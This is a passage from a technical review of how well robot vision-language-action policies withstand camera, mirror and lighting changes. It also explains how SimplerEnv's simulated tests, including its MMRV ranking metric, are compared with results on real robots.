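Pi-0 scores far higher here than the 13.8% it got under camera changes in LIBERO-Plus. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera further and excludes many tasks that its baseline policies could solve. The two evaluations may also have used differently trained copies of pi-0. Either score alone would be a misleading measure of how well pi-0 handles a new viewpoint.

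### A small policy against a pretrained one

Colosseum V2, by Morgan and colleagues, has 28 tasks and 19 perturbations, with 200 episodes for each task-perturbation pair. Sixteen tasks use one robot arm and 12 use two. The team compared pi-0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy that learns from the benchmark's demonstrations alone. Both learned from 100 unaltered demonstrations per task.

ACT succeeded more often than pi-0.5 in the nominal condition, averaging 29.2% on one-arm tasks and 44.5% on two-arm tasks, compared with 21.2% and 12.6% for pi-0.5. But visual changes affected ACT more, lowering its success by an average of about 29% on both sets of tasks, compared with 8% and 10% for pi-0.5. Morgan and colleagues suggest that pi-0.5 benefits from its earlier training on web images and from a larger vision network, with about 400 million parameters to ACT's 11 million.

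The nominal scores of Pi-0.5 and the one-arm version of ACT are harder to compare because the two policies trained on very different numbers of examples. ACT trained for 130,000 steps on batches of 256, or about 33 million examples in all, while Pi-0.5 trained for 500,000 steps on batches of four, or about 2 million. Pi-0.5's low nominal scores could therefore partly reflect too little training on the benchmark's tasks, a possibility also raised in the paper.

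### Mirrors

A mirror creates convincing images of objects where there is nothing to grasp. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed one or two upright mirrors beside a simulated table, or gave the tabletop a mirror finish. They tested five policies, including VLAs, world action models and the general language model GPT-6 Astra, on eight tasks.

Without mirrors, the policies succeeded in 61% to 73% of episodes. Adding mirrors lowered the success rate by 10.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and by 41 to 57 points for the other four, averaged over the three mirror arrangements. GPT-6 Astra had 40 episodes per arrangement, against 120 for the others, and had a different limit on its actions, so these results aren't a controlled ranking.

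An upright mirror is an obstacle as well as a source of reflections. To separate the two effects, the team replaced the mirrors with plain panels of the same shape for two of the policies. With two mirrors, the VLA WALL-OSS failed in 25 episodes that it completed with panels, and completed two that it failed with panels. Over 120 matched episodes, the reflections therefore account for a net 19 percentage points of the 52.5-point drop in success rate. With one mirror, the reflection accounts for only about 4 points of a 46-point drop, so any panel in that place would apparently have caused most of the drop.

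The mirrored tabletop is better evidence about reflections because it adds no obstacles. On three grasping tasks, the world action model VPP2 succeeded in 97.8% of episodes with the ordinary table and 4.4% with the mirrored one. In 95.6% of the mirrored episodes, the robot closed its gripper without grasping anything and then lifted the empty gripper.

### The wrist camera

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera. In episodes with a changed scene camera, it succeeded 56.4% of the time with both cameras and 10.4% with the scene camera alone. The wrist camera also raised the success rate under new lighting from 76.8% to 88.7%, but made no difference with new backgrounds.

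In a harsher test, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to almost zero when every image was black, but three policies still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time when only the scene camera was blacked out. They conclude that the wrist camera's close-up view explains much of the policies' resistance to lighting changes. This is plausible, though changing the lighting also alters the wrist camera's images.

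Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, removed the wrist image from pi-0.5 during training and testing. The policy succeeded 91.1% of the time with the scene camera in its usual place, but only 16.8% of the time under LIBERO-Plus's camera changes. It did worst when the camera's distance changed, succeeding 1.1% of the time, compared with 45.7% when the camera was turned in place. Pi-0.5 scores of 62% to 72% with both cameras therefore probably depend heavily on the wrist view, which the benchmark does not change.

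That protection disappears if the wrist camera moves. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested pi-0.5 on LIBERO's longest tasks. Its average success rate was 49.0% when they moved the scene camera and 28.6% when they moved the wrist camera. They report that shifting the wrist camera by 3 cm can halve the success rate.

### Training on changed scenes

If policies fail because they have seen only one viewpoint, training them on more viewpoints should help. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 successful demonstrations they had generated in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes and from 78.6% to 89.3% under image noise. Lighting and background scores were already above 90% and rose by two or three points. The overall success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, about the same as pi-0.5 reaches in Pham and colleagues' test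 without training on altered scenes.

Cui and colleagues tested the resulting policy, which they call OFT-Plus, on their own set of changes. The table compares it with ordinary OpenVLA-OFT, in percent.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera turned | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Scene camera moved | 59.0 | 78.7 |
| Field of view changed | 87.4 | 92.2 |
| Wrist camera shifted | 73.0 | 72.3 |
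| Arm moves in a rotated direction | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| Arm moves too far or not far enough | 91.0 | 91.1 |

Training on altered images produced gains only for the scene camera. It did not help with a shifted wrist camera, or with faults in the arm's movement that leave the images unchanged.

Even for the scene camera, the benefit depends on which views the training included. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data and tested it on a separate set of camera positions. It succeeded 88.1% of the time after small camera moves but only 42.1% after large ones.

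Huang and colleagues looked for a better way to use the same kind of data. They rendered each moment of a demonstration from the usual camera and from a moved one. The right movement is the same in both cases, so they penalised the policy for responding differently to the two images. Pi-0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in steps. If *u* is the correct adjustment, and *v*₀ and *v*p are the network's adjustments for the usual and moved views, the training loss is

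½(‖*v*₀ − *u*‖² + ‖*v*p − *u*‖²) + λ‖*v*p − *v*₀‖².

The first part pulls both answers towards the demonstration. The second adds a penalty for disagreement between them, and λ sets its weight.

With the wrist camera still removed, ordinary training on varied camera views raised success on the camera changes from 16.8% to 74.7%, but lowered nominal success from 91.1% to 78.7%. Training on the matched pairs raised success on the camera changes to 79.8% without the penalty and 87.2% with it, both with nominal success of about 94%. In a control that applied the penalty to images from unrelated moments, success on the camera changes was only 25.8%. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from matching views of the same situation and not from a general smoothing of the policy's output.

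### Designs for a moved camera

AnyCamVLA leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its input. A separate network converts images from the moved cameras to the view the training cameras would have had, at about 30 frames per second, and the policy acts on the converted images. Averaged over small, medium and large moves of the scene camera, this raised pi-0.5's success from 69.9% to 94.5%. Training pi-0.5 on many viewpoints instead gave 87.2%. For wrist camera moves on the longest tasks, AnyCamVLA raised success from 28.6% to 88.6%.

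The method requires the positions of both the old and new cameras. That requirement is reasonable after a planned change, when someone can measure the new position, but the method is less useful when somebody knocks a camera without noticing.

CamVLA, from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, avoids this requirement. An ordinary policy must turn an image into a movement relative to the robot's base, which requires some implicit knowledge of where the camera is. CamVLA divides the problem in two. One part of the network predicts the movement as seen from the camera, Δ*p*c, such as "10 cm to the left in the picture". Another estimates the rotation *R* between the camera and the robot's base. The movement sent to the robot is then

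Δ*p*b = *R* Δ*p*c.

An error in *R* rotates the movement by the same angle. If the estimate is off by 5 degrees, a 10 cm movement ends about 9 mm from where it should, and the policy can correct some of this when the next image arrives.

The team trained policies on simulated views 15 degrees apart and tested them on views in between. CamVLA raised average success from 33.2% to 51.4% for pi-0, and from 28.4% to 38.4% for GR00T N1.7. The gains are useful, but both policies still fail about half the time or more, even though the test views lie within the training range.

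The w²VLA policy lost less than two points to changes in lighting, backgrounds or image noise but 79 points to camera changes, which shows that resistance to new lighting and resistance to new viewpoints are separate abilities. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute the larger loss to how the policy handles an object's location. It receives the location as a position in the image and learns to convert that position into a movement for only one camera placement. The lighting result needs a caveat, because the simulator supplied the objects' outlines in this experiment, while a real robot would have to find them in the dimmed image.

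### Have the policies memorised their scenes?

LIBERO's standard test scenes closely resemble its training scenes, so a policy could do well by replaying the motion it learned for each one. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and some policies that score above 90% on the standard test fall to zero. The paper concludes that such high scores largely reflect memorisation.

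Fei and colleagues similarly found that several policies coped well when extra objects appeared but did much worse when the target object moved, as if they had learned a location to reach for rather than an object. OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the team asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and policies tended to carry out the original task.

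Li, Zhang and colleagues take a more favourable view. They argue that a moved camera mainly disrupts the part of the network that processes images, and that the part that produces movements still works. To test this, they froze pi-0.5 and learned only a simple correction to its image features:

*F*′ = (1 + γ) × *F* + β.

Here *F* is the list of 2,048 numbers with which the network describes each patch of the image. The correction scales and shifts each number by its own learned amounts, which are the same for every patch and every image. It uses about 4,000 learned values in a model with more than three billion.

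With one demonstration per task from the new viewpoints, this correction raised average success from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger adjustment inside the vision network, with 4.7 million parameters, reached 90.8%, while conventional fine-tuning with 467 million parameters reached 90.3%. Scores under changed lighting and textures were already about 96% before any adaptation, so they had little room to improve.

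This is strong evidence that moving the camera leaves most of the policy's skill intact. AnyCamVLA supports the same conclusion, since it restores success without changing the policy. But neither result rules out memorisation, because the tasks and objects stay the same. A policy that had memorised one motion per scene would also recover once its images looked familiar again. Moving the target or changing the instruction is a better test of whether the skill is general.

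Newer policies cope better when objects are moved, though not reliably. In Pham and colleagues' test on LIBERO-Plus's changes to object layout, pi-0.5 scores 86.4% and pi-0 scores 68.9%. Pi-0.5's score is hard to explain if it only replays fixed motions. In Colosseum V2, however, randomising the objects' starting positions remained a major problem for both ACT and pi-0.5. Memorisation probably explains much of the failure of the weakest 2025 policies, and less of pi-0.5's.

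### Checks on real robots

Several of these teams also ran tests on real robots, and the effects generally went in the same direction. Liu and colleagues tested pi-0.5 on four real tasks, with ten trials of each. It succeeded 77.5% of the time without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. The policies and tasks differed from those in the simulated experiment, so the sizes of the drops can't be compared. With a real camera in an unfamiliar position, Huang and colleagues' training method raised success on three tasks from 53.3% to 74.4%.

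CamVLA's real trials covered five household tasks, with the camera moved around the robot in steps. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Policy | Usual position | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
| pi-0 with CamVLA | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 33.0 |

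CamVLA helped at every angle, including the usual camera position, so only part of the gain is extra robustness. At 15 degrees, pi-0 lost 75% of its usual success without CamVLA and 63% with it.

Morgan and colleagues made the most direct comparison of effect sizes. They rebuilt five Colosseum V2 tasks on a real robot, trained ACT on 60 real demonstrations of each, and ran 20 trials in each of seven conditions. Across the 35 pairs of simulated and real success rates, R² was 0.49, so about half the variation in one set remained unexplained by the other. The fitted line was

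simulated success = 0.86 × real success + 15.1,

which puts simulated success at about 32% for a task with 20% real success. Agreement was better on relative changes. After the team divided each success rate by its nominal value, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 points on average. Chance alone would produce a sizeable part of that gap, since a success rate of 50% measured over 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 points.

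The seven conditions included new colours for the light, table, background and target object, but no camera change. The comparison therefore does not test how well Colosseum V2 predicts the size of the camera effect on a real robot.

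## How SimplerEnv copies a real test scene

With SimplerEnv, the tester runs the same policy on the real robot and in a simulated copy of the test scene. In the Colosseum V2 comparison, by contrast, Morgan and colleagues trained one copy of ACT on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones. The simulated and real success rates therefore came from different policies, which makes them harder to compare.

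Li and colleagues built SimplerEnv mainly for developers who have to choose between versions of a policy. The simulator only has to rank those versions correctly, so the team could leave out a lot of detail. An exact copy of a test scene would need skilled digital artists and measurements of each object's friction and centre of mass.

### Measuring whether the order holds

Suppose a team tests *N* policies, and policy *i* has a success rate of *R*ᵢ on the real robot and *S*ᵢ in the simulator. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

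*r* = Σᵢ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*) / √[Σᵢ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² × Σᵢ (*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)²],

where *R̄* and *S̄* are the averages over all the policies. It is 1 when the pairs of success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relationship, and −1 when they lie on a falling line.

Li and colleagues report *r* but point out two weaknesses. First, *r* is lower when the relationship between real and simulated success rates isn't linear, even if the simulator ranks the policies correctly. If three policies succeed 90%, 50% and 10% of the time in reality and 95%, 10% and 5% in simulation, the order is the same but *r* is only 0.89. Second, *r* is very sensitive to noise when the policies are about equally good. Real success rates of 50%, 49% and 48%, paired with simulated rates of 48%, 49% and 50%, give an *r* of −1, although a few lucky episodes could account for the differences.

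The Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to the policies' ranks instead of their success rates, so a curved relationship between simulated and real success rates doesn't lower it as long as both rise together. But swapping two neighbouring policies lowers it by the same amount whether their real success rates differ by 2 percentage points or by 40.

Li and colleagues therefore devised the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each mistake by its real size. For a pair of policies, the violation is

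*V*(*i*, *j*) = |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| if the simulator puts the two in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

The score takes the worst violation for each policy and averages them:

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *V*(*i*, *j*).

The score is 0 when the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as the real tests, and the worst possible score is 1. A tie in the simulator also counts as a mistake, counted against the policy that does worse in reality, so a simulator in which every policy fails does not get a perfect score.

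An invented example shows how the measures differ. Simulator 1 reverses the ranking of policies B and C, which perform almost equally well in reality, while Simulator 2 reverses the ranking of A and B, whose real performance differs widely.

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Policy B | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Policy C | 48% | 35% | 20% |
| Pearson *r* | | 0.99 | 0.04 |
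| Spearman correlation | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MMRV | | 0.013 | 0.267 |

The Spearman correlation is the same for both simulators, but Simulator 2's MMRV is 20 times as high. A developer who relied on Simulator 2 would discard by far the best policy.

MMRV has limitations too, which is a good reason to report *r* beside it. It cannot exceed the largest real difference between two policies, so it is low whenever the policies perform about equally well in reality, even if the simulator ranks them at random. It also ignores the size of the simulated differences, whereas *r* shows whether larger gains in simulation go with larger gains in reality.

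Neither measure shows whether simulated success rates are close to the real ones. If a simulator turned real rates of 90%, 50% and 10% into 3%, 2% and 1%, it would get a perfect *r* of 1 and a perfect MMRV of 0. It would still be useless for robustness tests, because a policy that starts at 3% has almost no room to fall. Li and colleagues use a separate Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether a policy's real and simulated outcomes differ by more than chance would explain.

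### Two robots and their tasks

SimplerEnv copies two set-ups that many laboratories already knew. One uses the Google Robot, which has one arm and a camera in its head and supplied RT-1's training data. The other uses the WidowX 250, a small tabletop arm filmed by a webcam, and copies scenes from BridgeData V2, a public collection of WidowX recordings. Li and colleagues count eight task families across the two robots.

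| Robot | Task | Starting arrangements | Real episodes per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Robot | Pick up an empty Coke can | 3 orientations × 25 positions | 75 |
| Google Robot | Move one object near another | 5 sets of objects × 2 layouts × 6 choices of object and target | 60 |
| Google Robot | Open or close a drawer | 9 robot positions × 3 drawers × 2 actions | 54 |
| Google Robot | Open the top drawer and put an apple in it | 3 robot positions × 9 apple positions | 27 |
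| WidowX | Put a spoon on a towel | 12 placements × 2 orientations | 24 |
| WidowX | Put a carrot on a plate | 12 placements × 2 orientations | 24 |
| WidowX | Stack a green block on a yellow one | 12 placements × 2 spacings | 24 |
| WidowX | Put an eggplant in a basket | Random positions in a sink | 24 |

Other task counts are higher because they include each drawer or can orientation separately. RoboVerse, a robotics platform whose developers rebuilt the whole suite, lists 25 tasks, 21 of them for the Google Robot.

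### Matching the movements

A policy learns to command a particular arm. If the simulated arm moves more slowly or less far on the same command, the hand ends up in the wrong place even when the command would be right for the real arm.

Each joint of the simulated arm has a controller that works like a spring with a shock absorber. It drives the joint with a turning force of

τ = *p*(*q*goal − *q*) − *dv*,

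where *q* is the joint's current angle, *q*goal the angle it should reach and *v* its speed. The stiffness *p* sets how hard the controller pulls towards the goal, and the damping *d* resists motion. With too little stiffness the arm lags behind its commands, and with too little damping it overshoots.

System identification means tuning such values until the simulated robot moves like the real one. Li and colleagues do this with a small sample of existing demonstrations. They start the simulated arm in the recorded pose, send it the recorded commands in order, and compare the path of its hand with the real path. No policy is involved, and nothing corrects the arm if it drifts.

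Let *x*ₜ be the real hand's position at moment *t* and *Q*ₜ its orientation, written as a rotation matrix. The same letters with a prime stand for the simulated hand, and *T* is the number of moments. The two errors are

*L*position = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*x*ₜ − *x*′ₜ‖

*L*rotation = (1/*T*) Σₜ arcsin(‖*Q*ₜ − *Q*′ₜ‖F / 2√2),

and the loss to minimise is their sum, *L* = *L*position + *L*rotation. The position error is the average distance between the two hands. In the rotation error, ‖·‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared matrix entries, and the whole arcsine works out as half the angle between the two orientations, in radians. With positions in metres, an average error of 1 cm therefore adds as much to the loss as an average error of about 1.1 degrees.

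The team uses simulated annealing to find a stiffness and damping that give a low loss. This search method tries random changes and keeps those that lower the loss. It also accepts some that raise it, especially early on, which helps it escape a mediocre solution that small adjustments can't improve. The team runs three rounds, and each new round starts from the best values so far and searches a narrower range.

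When the simulated Google Robot replayed a demonstration of picking up a can, it missed the can with stiffness and damping values copied from the real robot's controller, but grasped it with the tuned values.

SimplerEnv still simplifies timing. The real Google Robot's controller doesn't wait for one movement to finish before accepting the next command. According to *ADDING NEW ENVS ROBOTS*, SimplerEnv's guide to building new scenes, the simulator replaces this with a fixed rate of three commands per second. In SimplerEnv's sample code, simulated time advances only after the policy produces a command, so slow computation doesn't hurt a policy's performance the way it might on a real robot.

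SimplerEnv models the objects much less precisely than the arm. Li and colleagues give most of them a uniform density, looked up by material with Google or GPT-4, and a friction value that suits the material. For the empty can, they calculate density by looking up its mass and dividing by its volume. The invisible shapes that determine contact can also differ from the visible ones. The guide suggests flattening the bottoms of cans to stop them wobbling, and building the carrot's contact shape from simple solids because it may otherwise roll off the plate. These changes keep the simulation stable, but they could make a task slightly easier than it is in reality.

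### Pasting the robot into a photograph

Visual matching is Li and colleagues' main method for making the simulated image look real. The tester takes the first frame of a video of a real test and erases the robot and the movable objects with an online retouching tool, leaving a picture of the empty table and the room behind it. The tester then adjusts the simulated camera and robot until fixed edges, such as those of the table, roughly line up with the picture.

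During an episode, the simulator renders an image *I*sim and a mask *M* for each step. The mask is 1 at every pixel that shows the arm or an object the robot can move, and 0 everywhere else. The policy receives the combined image

*I*′ = *M* ⊙ *I*sim + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *I*real,

where *I*real is the retouched photograph and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. As the arm moves, the mask moves with it, while the photograph stays the same. Film-makers do something similar when they replace a green screen behind an actor.

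The pasted background was not always enough, because the policies also reacted to how the arm and objects looked. When a simulated object looks wrong, the team cuts the real object out of a photograph, adjusts the simulated one until the outlines match, and projects the photographed colours onto its surface. An image-generating model can fill in the sides the photograph doesn't show. Where the texture is already close, as on the robot's arm, someone can pick a colour from a real image and apply it with a paint program.

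The arm's apparent colour changes with the light as it moves, so no single colour matches a whole episode. Li and colleagues made four coloured versions of the Google Robot's arm and gripper, tested each policy with all four, and averaged the results. A score on the can task therefore comes from 300 simulated episodes instead of 75. For Octo, whose output is partly random, the team also averaged over three random seeds, which brings the total to 900. The WidowX arm looks black throughout, so one version is enough. Averaging makes the score less dependent on any one colour, but the score of a policy that is highly sensitive to the arm's appearance, such as Octo-Base, still depends on which four colours the team picked.

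When a policy behaves strangely in the simulator, the simulated images may not be the cause. To check, SimplerEnv's debugging scripts can feed the policy frames from a real video instead. If its movements are still wrong, the software may be interpreting the policy's commands incorrectly, for example by taking the numbers in the wrong order.

### Averaging over rendered scenes

Li and colleagues' alternative, variant aggregation, uses no photograph. The whole scene is computer graphics, adapted from a published set of furnished rooms called ReplicaCAD. The team makes a base scene and then up to two variants for each of four features:

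- the background, with different rooms
- the lighting, darker and brighter
- the distracting objects, fewer and more
- the table texture, a plain colour and a complex pattern

If a policy's success rate in scene *k* is *S*ₖ, its final score over *K* scenes is the plain average, (1/*K*) Σₖ *S*ₖ.

The idea of averaging over many rendered scenes comes from domain randomization. Any one scene may suit a policy or confuse it, and averaging should even out these effects. But it can't remove an error that all the scenes share, and all of these scenes look rendered. Suppose policy A succeeds 80% of the time in reality and policy B 60%, but A loses 40 percentage points in any rendered scene and B only 10. B then scores higher than A in every variant, 50% to 40%, and therefore also on average.

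Simulated results agreed less closely with results on the real Google Robot under variant aggregation (average *r* of 0.78 over three groups of tasks) than under visual matching (0.92). Li and colleagues explain that some policies are more sensitive than others to the difference between real and simulated images, and that the rendered variants increase this difference. They recommend visual matching as the default.

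### Why camera tests need the rendered scenes

Following that recommendation makes it harder to test changed scenes, because the photograph fixes the camera angle, lighting and table as they were when it was taken.

The camera is the hardest of these to change. Take an image 512 pixels high with a vertical field of view of 45 degrees. By the formula for *f* given earlier, the zoom factor is about 618 pixels, so turning the simulated camera by 5 degrees shifts an object near the centre of the image by

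618 × tan 5° ≈ 54 pixels,

or about a tenth of the picture's height. The can and the arm would slide across a table that had not moved. Software could warp the photograph to imitate a turn of the camera, apart from the strip that comes into view at the edge. It could not do the same for a camera in a new position, which would bring into view surfaces that the photograph doesn't contain. Later researchers have dealt with this by scanning the scene in three dimensions.

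Even in the nominal condition, the Google Robot's drawer tasks need a separate background photograph for each of the nine spots where the robot stands, because the camera moves with the robot. A wrist camera would need a new background at every step. This is a serious limitation, since policies such as pi-0.5 rely heavily on the wrist camera when the scene camera moves.

Lighting has a similar problem, because dimming the simulated lamp would darken the arm and the can but not the photographed table. The colours projected onto the objects also include the light in the original photo, so a highlight on a can would stay in place if the lamp moved. The table's texture is part of the photograph too, so changing it would mean editing the image or taking another one.

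The method also loses some shadows. Any shadow the simulated arm casts on the simulated table disappears when the photograph covers that table. A shadow on the cabinet remains visible because the cabinet is part of the pasted foreground. According to the guide, the drawer tasks need ray tracing, a slower kind of rendering that follows the paths of light, because the policies rely heavily on shadows and contrasts in brightness to work out depth. On the tabletop, a missing shadow could make it harder for a policy to tell how far the gripper is above the can.

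Li and colleagues ran their own simulated robustness tests in the fully rendered scenes. They used the variants of background, lighting, distracting objects and table texture described above, and added two more, one with the camera aimed lower and one with it aimed higher. The tests of changed scenes therefore use images that look less like the real ones than the images used to compare policies in the nominal condition.

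Robustness results from rendered scenes may still be accurate, despite the scenes' weaker agreement with real tests. The *r* of 0.78 describes how well the averaged scores match the real success rates of different policies, whereas a robustness test compares one policy's success in rendered scenes before and after a change. If rendering lowers both success rates by the same number of points, the absolute drop between them is unaffected. This fails if rendering has already pushed the policy's success close to zero, or if the policy reacts differently to a dark rendered room than to a dark real one. Only testing the same change in both rendered and real scenes can show whether the drops match.

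### Speed and the work of building a scene

SimplerEnv's original version uses the SAPIEN simulator. On a consumer graphics card, it renders a single scene at about 3,500 simulation steps per second. One second of robot time takes 500 steps, so the simulation runs about seven times as fast as a real test.

Tao, Xiang and colleagues rebuilt four of SimplerEnv's tasks in ManiSkill3, a simulator that runs many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor (*Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI*, 2024). They report that they could test policies such as Octo at 60 to 100 times the speed of a real robot, about ten times as fast as the original SimplerEnv, and that the results agreed with real ones about as well. At 60 times real speed, 5,000 one-minute episodes would take less than an hour and a half instead of more than 80 hours.

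For the faster version, ManiSkill's documentation page *Digital Twins* lists the four WidowX tasks but none for the Google Robot. ManiSkill3 can give every copy of a scene its own camera position and textures, which would suit robustness tests well. But Tao and colleagues kept the pasted photograph, so these scenes are still limited to one camera view.

Li and colleagues also mostly limited the suite to rigid objects, whose physics current simulators handle best. Folding clothes or coiling a cable would need a different kind of simulation. A later paper, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, extends simulated testing to packing soft toys and routing rope.

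Building a new scene still requires someone to retouch the photograph, find or scan the objects, correct their sizes, and line up the camera. Furniture with moving parts takes the most effort, and the team modelled the cabinet by hand from precise measurements. A laboratory with a different robot would also have to repeat the system identification to get meaningful simulated results.

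## The original comparison of SimplerEnv with real robots

To test SimplerEnv in 2024, Li and colleagues ran six policies on the Google Robot's drawer, apple, can and object-moving tasks, with up to 216 real episodes per policy. They also ran three policies on four WidowX tasks, with about 96 real episodes per policy. The total was roughly 1,500 real episodes.

The comparison covers only policies from 2024 or earlier, and Jain, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that simulated and real results still correlate poorly for state-of-the-art policies.

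Three of the six Google Robot policies are RT-1 checkpoints saved after about 1,100, 58,000 and 400,000 training steps, which the paper labels "Begin", "15%" and "Converged". The "Begin" checkpoint had barely been trained, so it should be easy to rank near the bottom in simulation.

### Ranking the policies

The table gives success rates in percent, with the real rate before the simulated one. The simulated scenes use visual matching, which pastes a photograph of the real background into the simulated image.

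| Policy | Pick up can | Move object near another | Open or close drawer | Put apple in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (Converged) | 85.3 / 85.7 | 63.3 / 44.2 | 87.0 / 73.0 | 18.5 / 6.5 |
| RT-1 (15%) | 92.0 / 71.0 | 58.3 / 35.4 | 79.6 / 56.5 | 18.5 / 13.0 |
| RT-1-X | 76.0 / 56.7 | 45.0 / 31.7 | 63.0 / 59.7 | 40.7 / 21.3 |
| RT-2-X | 90.7 / 78.7 | 73.3 / 77.9 | 48.1 / 25.0 | 7.4 / 3.7 |
| Octo-Base | 29.3 / 17.0 | 35.0 / 4.2 | 33.3 / 22.7 | 0 / 0 |
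| RT-1 (Begin) | 13.3 / 2.7 | 1.7 / 5.0 | 0 / 13.9 | 0 / 0 |
| *Pearson r* | 0.976 | 0.855 | 0.915 | 0.969 |
| *MMRV* | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.055 | 0.000 |

RT-1 (Begin) has a real drawer score of zero from only two episodes, because the operators stopped for fear of damaging the robot.

Li and colleagues compared visual matching with two other methods. Variant aggregation averages results over fully rendered scenes. Validation error needs no simulator and measures how far a policy's predicted movements are from those a person made in recorded demonstrations. The next table averages each method's results over the first three tasks.

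| Method | r, as summarised | MMRV, as summarised | r, corrected | MMRV, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual matching | 0.924 | 0.056 | 0.915 | 0.066 |
| Variant aggregation | 0.778 | 0.143 | 0.861 | 0.172 |
| Validation error | 0.308 | 0.375 | 0.319 | 0.389 |

The corrected columns are there because the preprint gives conflicting figures for the drawer task. For visual matching, its summary table gives an r of 0.942 and an MMRV of 0.027, while a more detailed table gives 0.915 and 0.055. Recalculating from the individual success rates reproduces the detailed figures for both simulated methods, so those are probably correct.

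The correction hardly affects visual matching, but it raises the average r for variant aggregation from 0.78 to 0.86. Visual matching, which uses a pasted photograph, therefore has little more than a third of the advantage in r that the summary suggests. This is good news for robustness testing, which needs the rendered scenes used in variant aggregation. Visual matching still does clearly better on MMRV. On the drawer tasks, variant aggregation ranked RT-2-X first, although RT-2-X succeeded only 48% of the time on the real robot, compared with 87% for RT-1 (Converged).

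Validation error predicted real-robot performance poorly, which fits the earlier point that a policy can copy recordings closely without finishing the task. On the WidowX tasks its r was always negative, meaning that policies with smaller errors tended to do worse on the robot. However, this method was tested on only 25 recordings per robot, and those for the Google Robot came from the training data because no separate set was public.

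### How a low MMRV can hide a reversed podium

On the can task, the simulator ranked the three best policies in reverse order, yet r is 0.976 and MMRV is only 0.031.

| Policy | Real successes out of 75 | Real rate | Simulated rate | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15%) | 69 | 0.920 | 0.710 | 0.067 |
| RT-2-X | 68 | 0.907 | 0.787 | 0.053 |
| RT-1 (Converged) | 64 | 0.853 | 0.857 | 0.067 |
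| RT-1-X | 57 | 0.760 | 0.567 | 0 |
| Octo-Base | 22 | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | 10 | 0.133 | 0.027 | 0 |

RT-1 (15%) is in the wrong order with both RT-2-X and RT-1 (Converged). The real differences are 0.013 and 0.067, and MMRV takes the larger. RT-2-X is misordered with the same two rivals, by 0.013 and 0.053, so its worst violation is 0.053. For RT-1 (Converged) the worst is again 0.067. The other three policies are in the right place, and the average is

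MMRV = (0.067 + 0.053 + 0.067 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 0.031.

Similarly, Pearson r stays high because Octo-Base and RT-1 (Begin) score so far below the rest, both in reality and in simulation, that they almost entirely determine the slope of the fitted line. For the top three policies alone, r is −0.94.

This leniency is defensible. The best policy beat the third-best by five successes in 75, and at these success rates each measurement has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points. Another 75 episodes with each policy could easily have produced a different order. A heavy penalty here would lower the simulator's score for not reproducing chance results.

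The simulated ranking is less likely to be due to chance, because RT-1 (Converged) led RT-1 (15%) by almost 15 points, with 300 simulated episodes each. Li and colleagues observe that RT-1 (15%) is one of the two policies whose success changes most between reality and simulation, which they attribute to sensitivity to how the scene looks. If they are right, running more simulated episodes would only make the tester more confident in a ranking that the real tests do not support.

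For choosing the best policy, a more direct measure is how much real success a developer would lose by picking the one that scores highest in simulation. On the can task, that policy is RT-1 (Converged), whose real success rate is 6.7 points below the best. Choosing one of the six policies at random would lose about 28 points on average. On the other three tasks, the policy that scored highest in simulation was also the best on the real robot.

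MMRV and this loss can rank tasks in opposite orders. The task of moving one object near another has a worse MMRV than the can task, 0.111 against 0.031, even though the simulator ranked its top four policies correctly. The whole penalty comes from swapping the bottom two, which would not matter to a developer looking for the best policy. Octo-Base scored 4.2% in simulation and RT-1 (Begin) 5.0%, while their real success rates were 35.0% and 1.7%.

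The score also depends on which policies the testers include. Li and colleagues added an RT-1 policy trained only on can demonstrations, which succeeded 68.0% of the time in reality and 40.3% in simulation. The simulator ranked this policy correctly, so MMRV fell to 0.027, although its ranking of the top policies was as wrong as before. Adding more weak policies would lower MMRV further.

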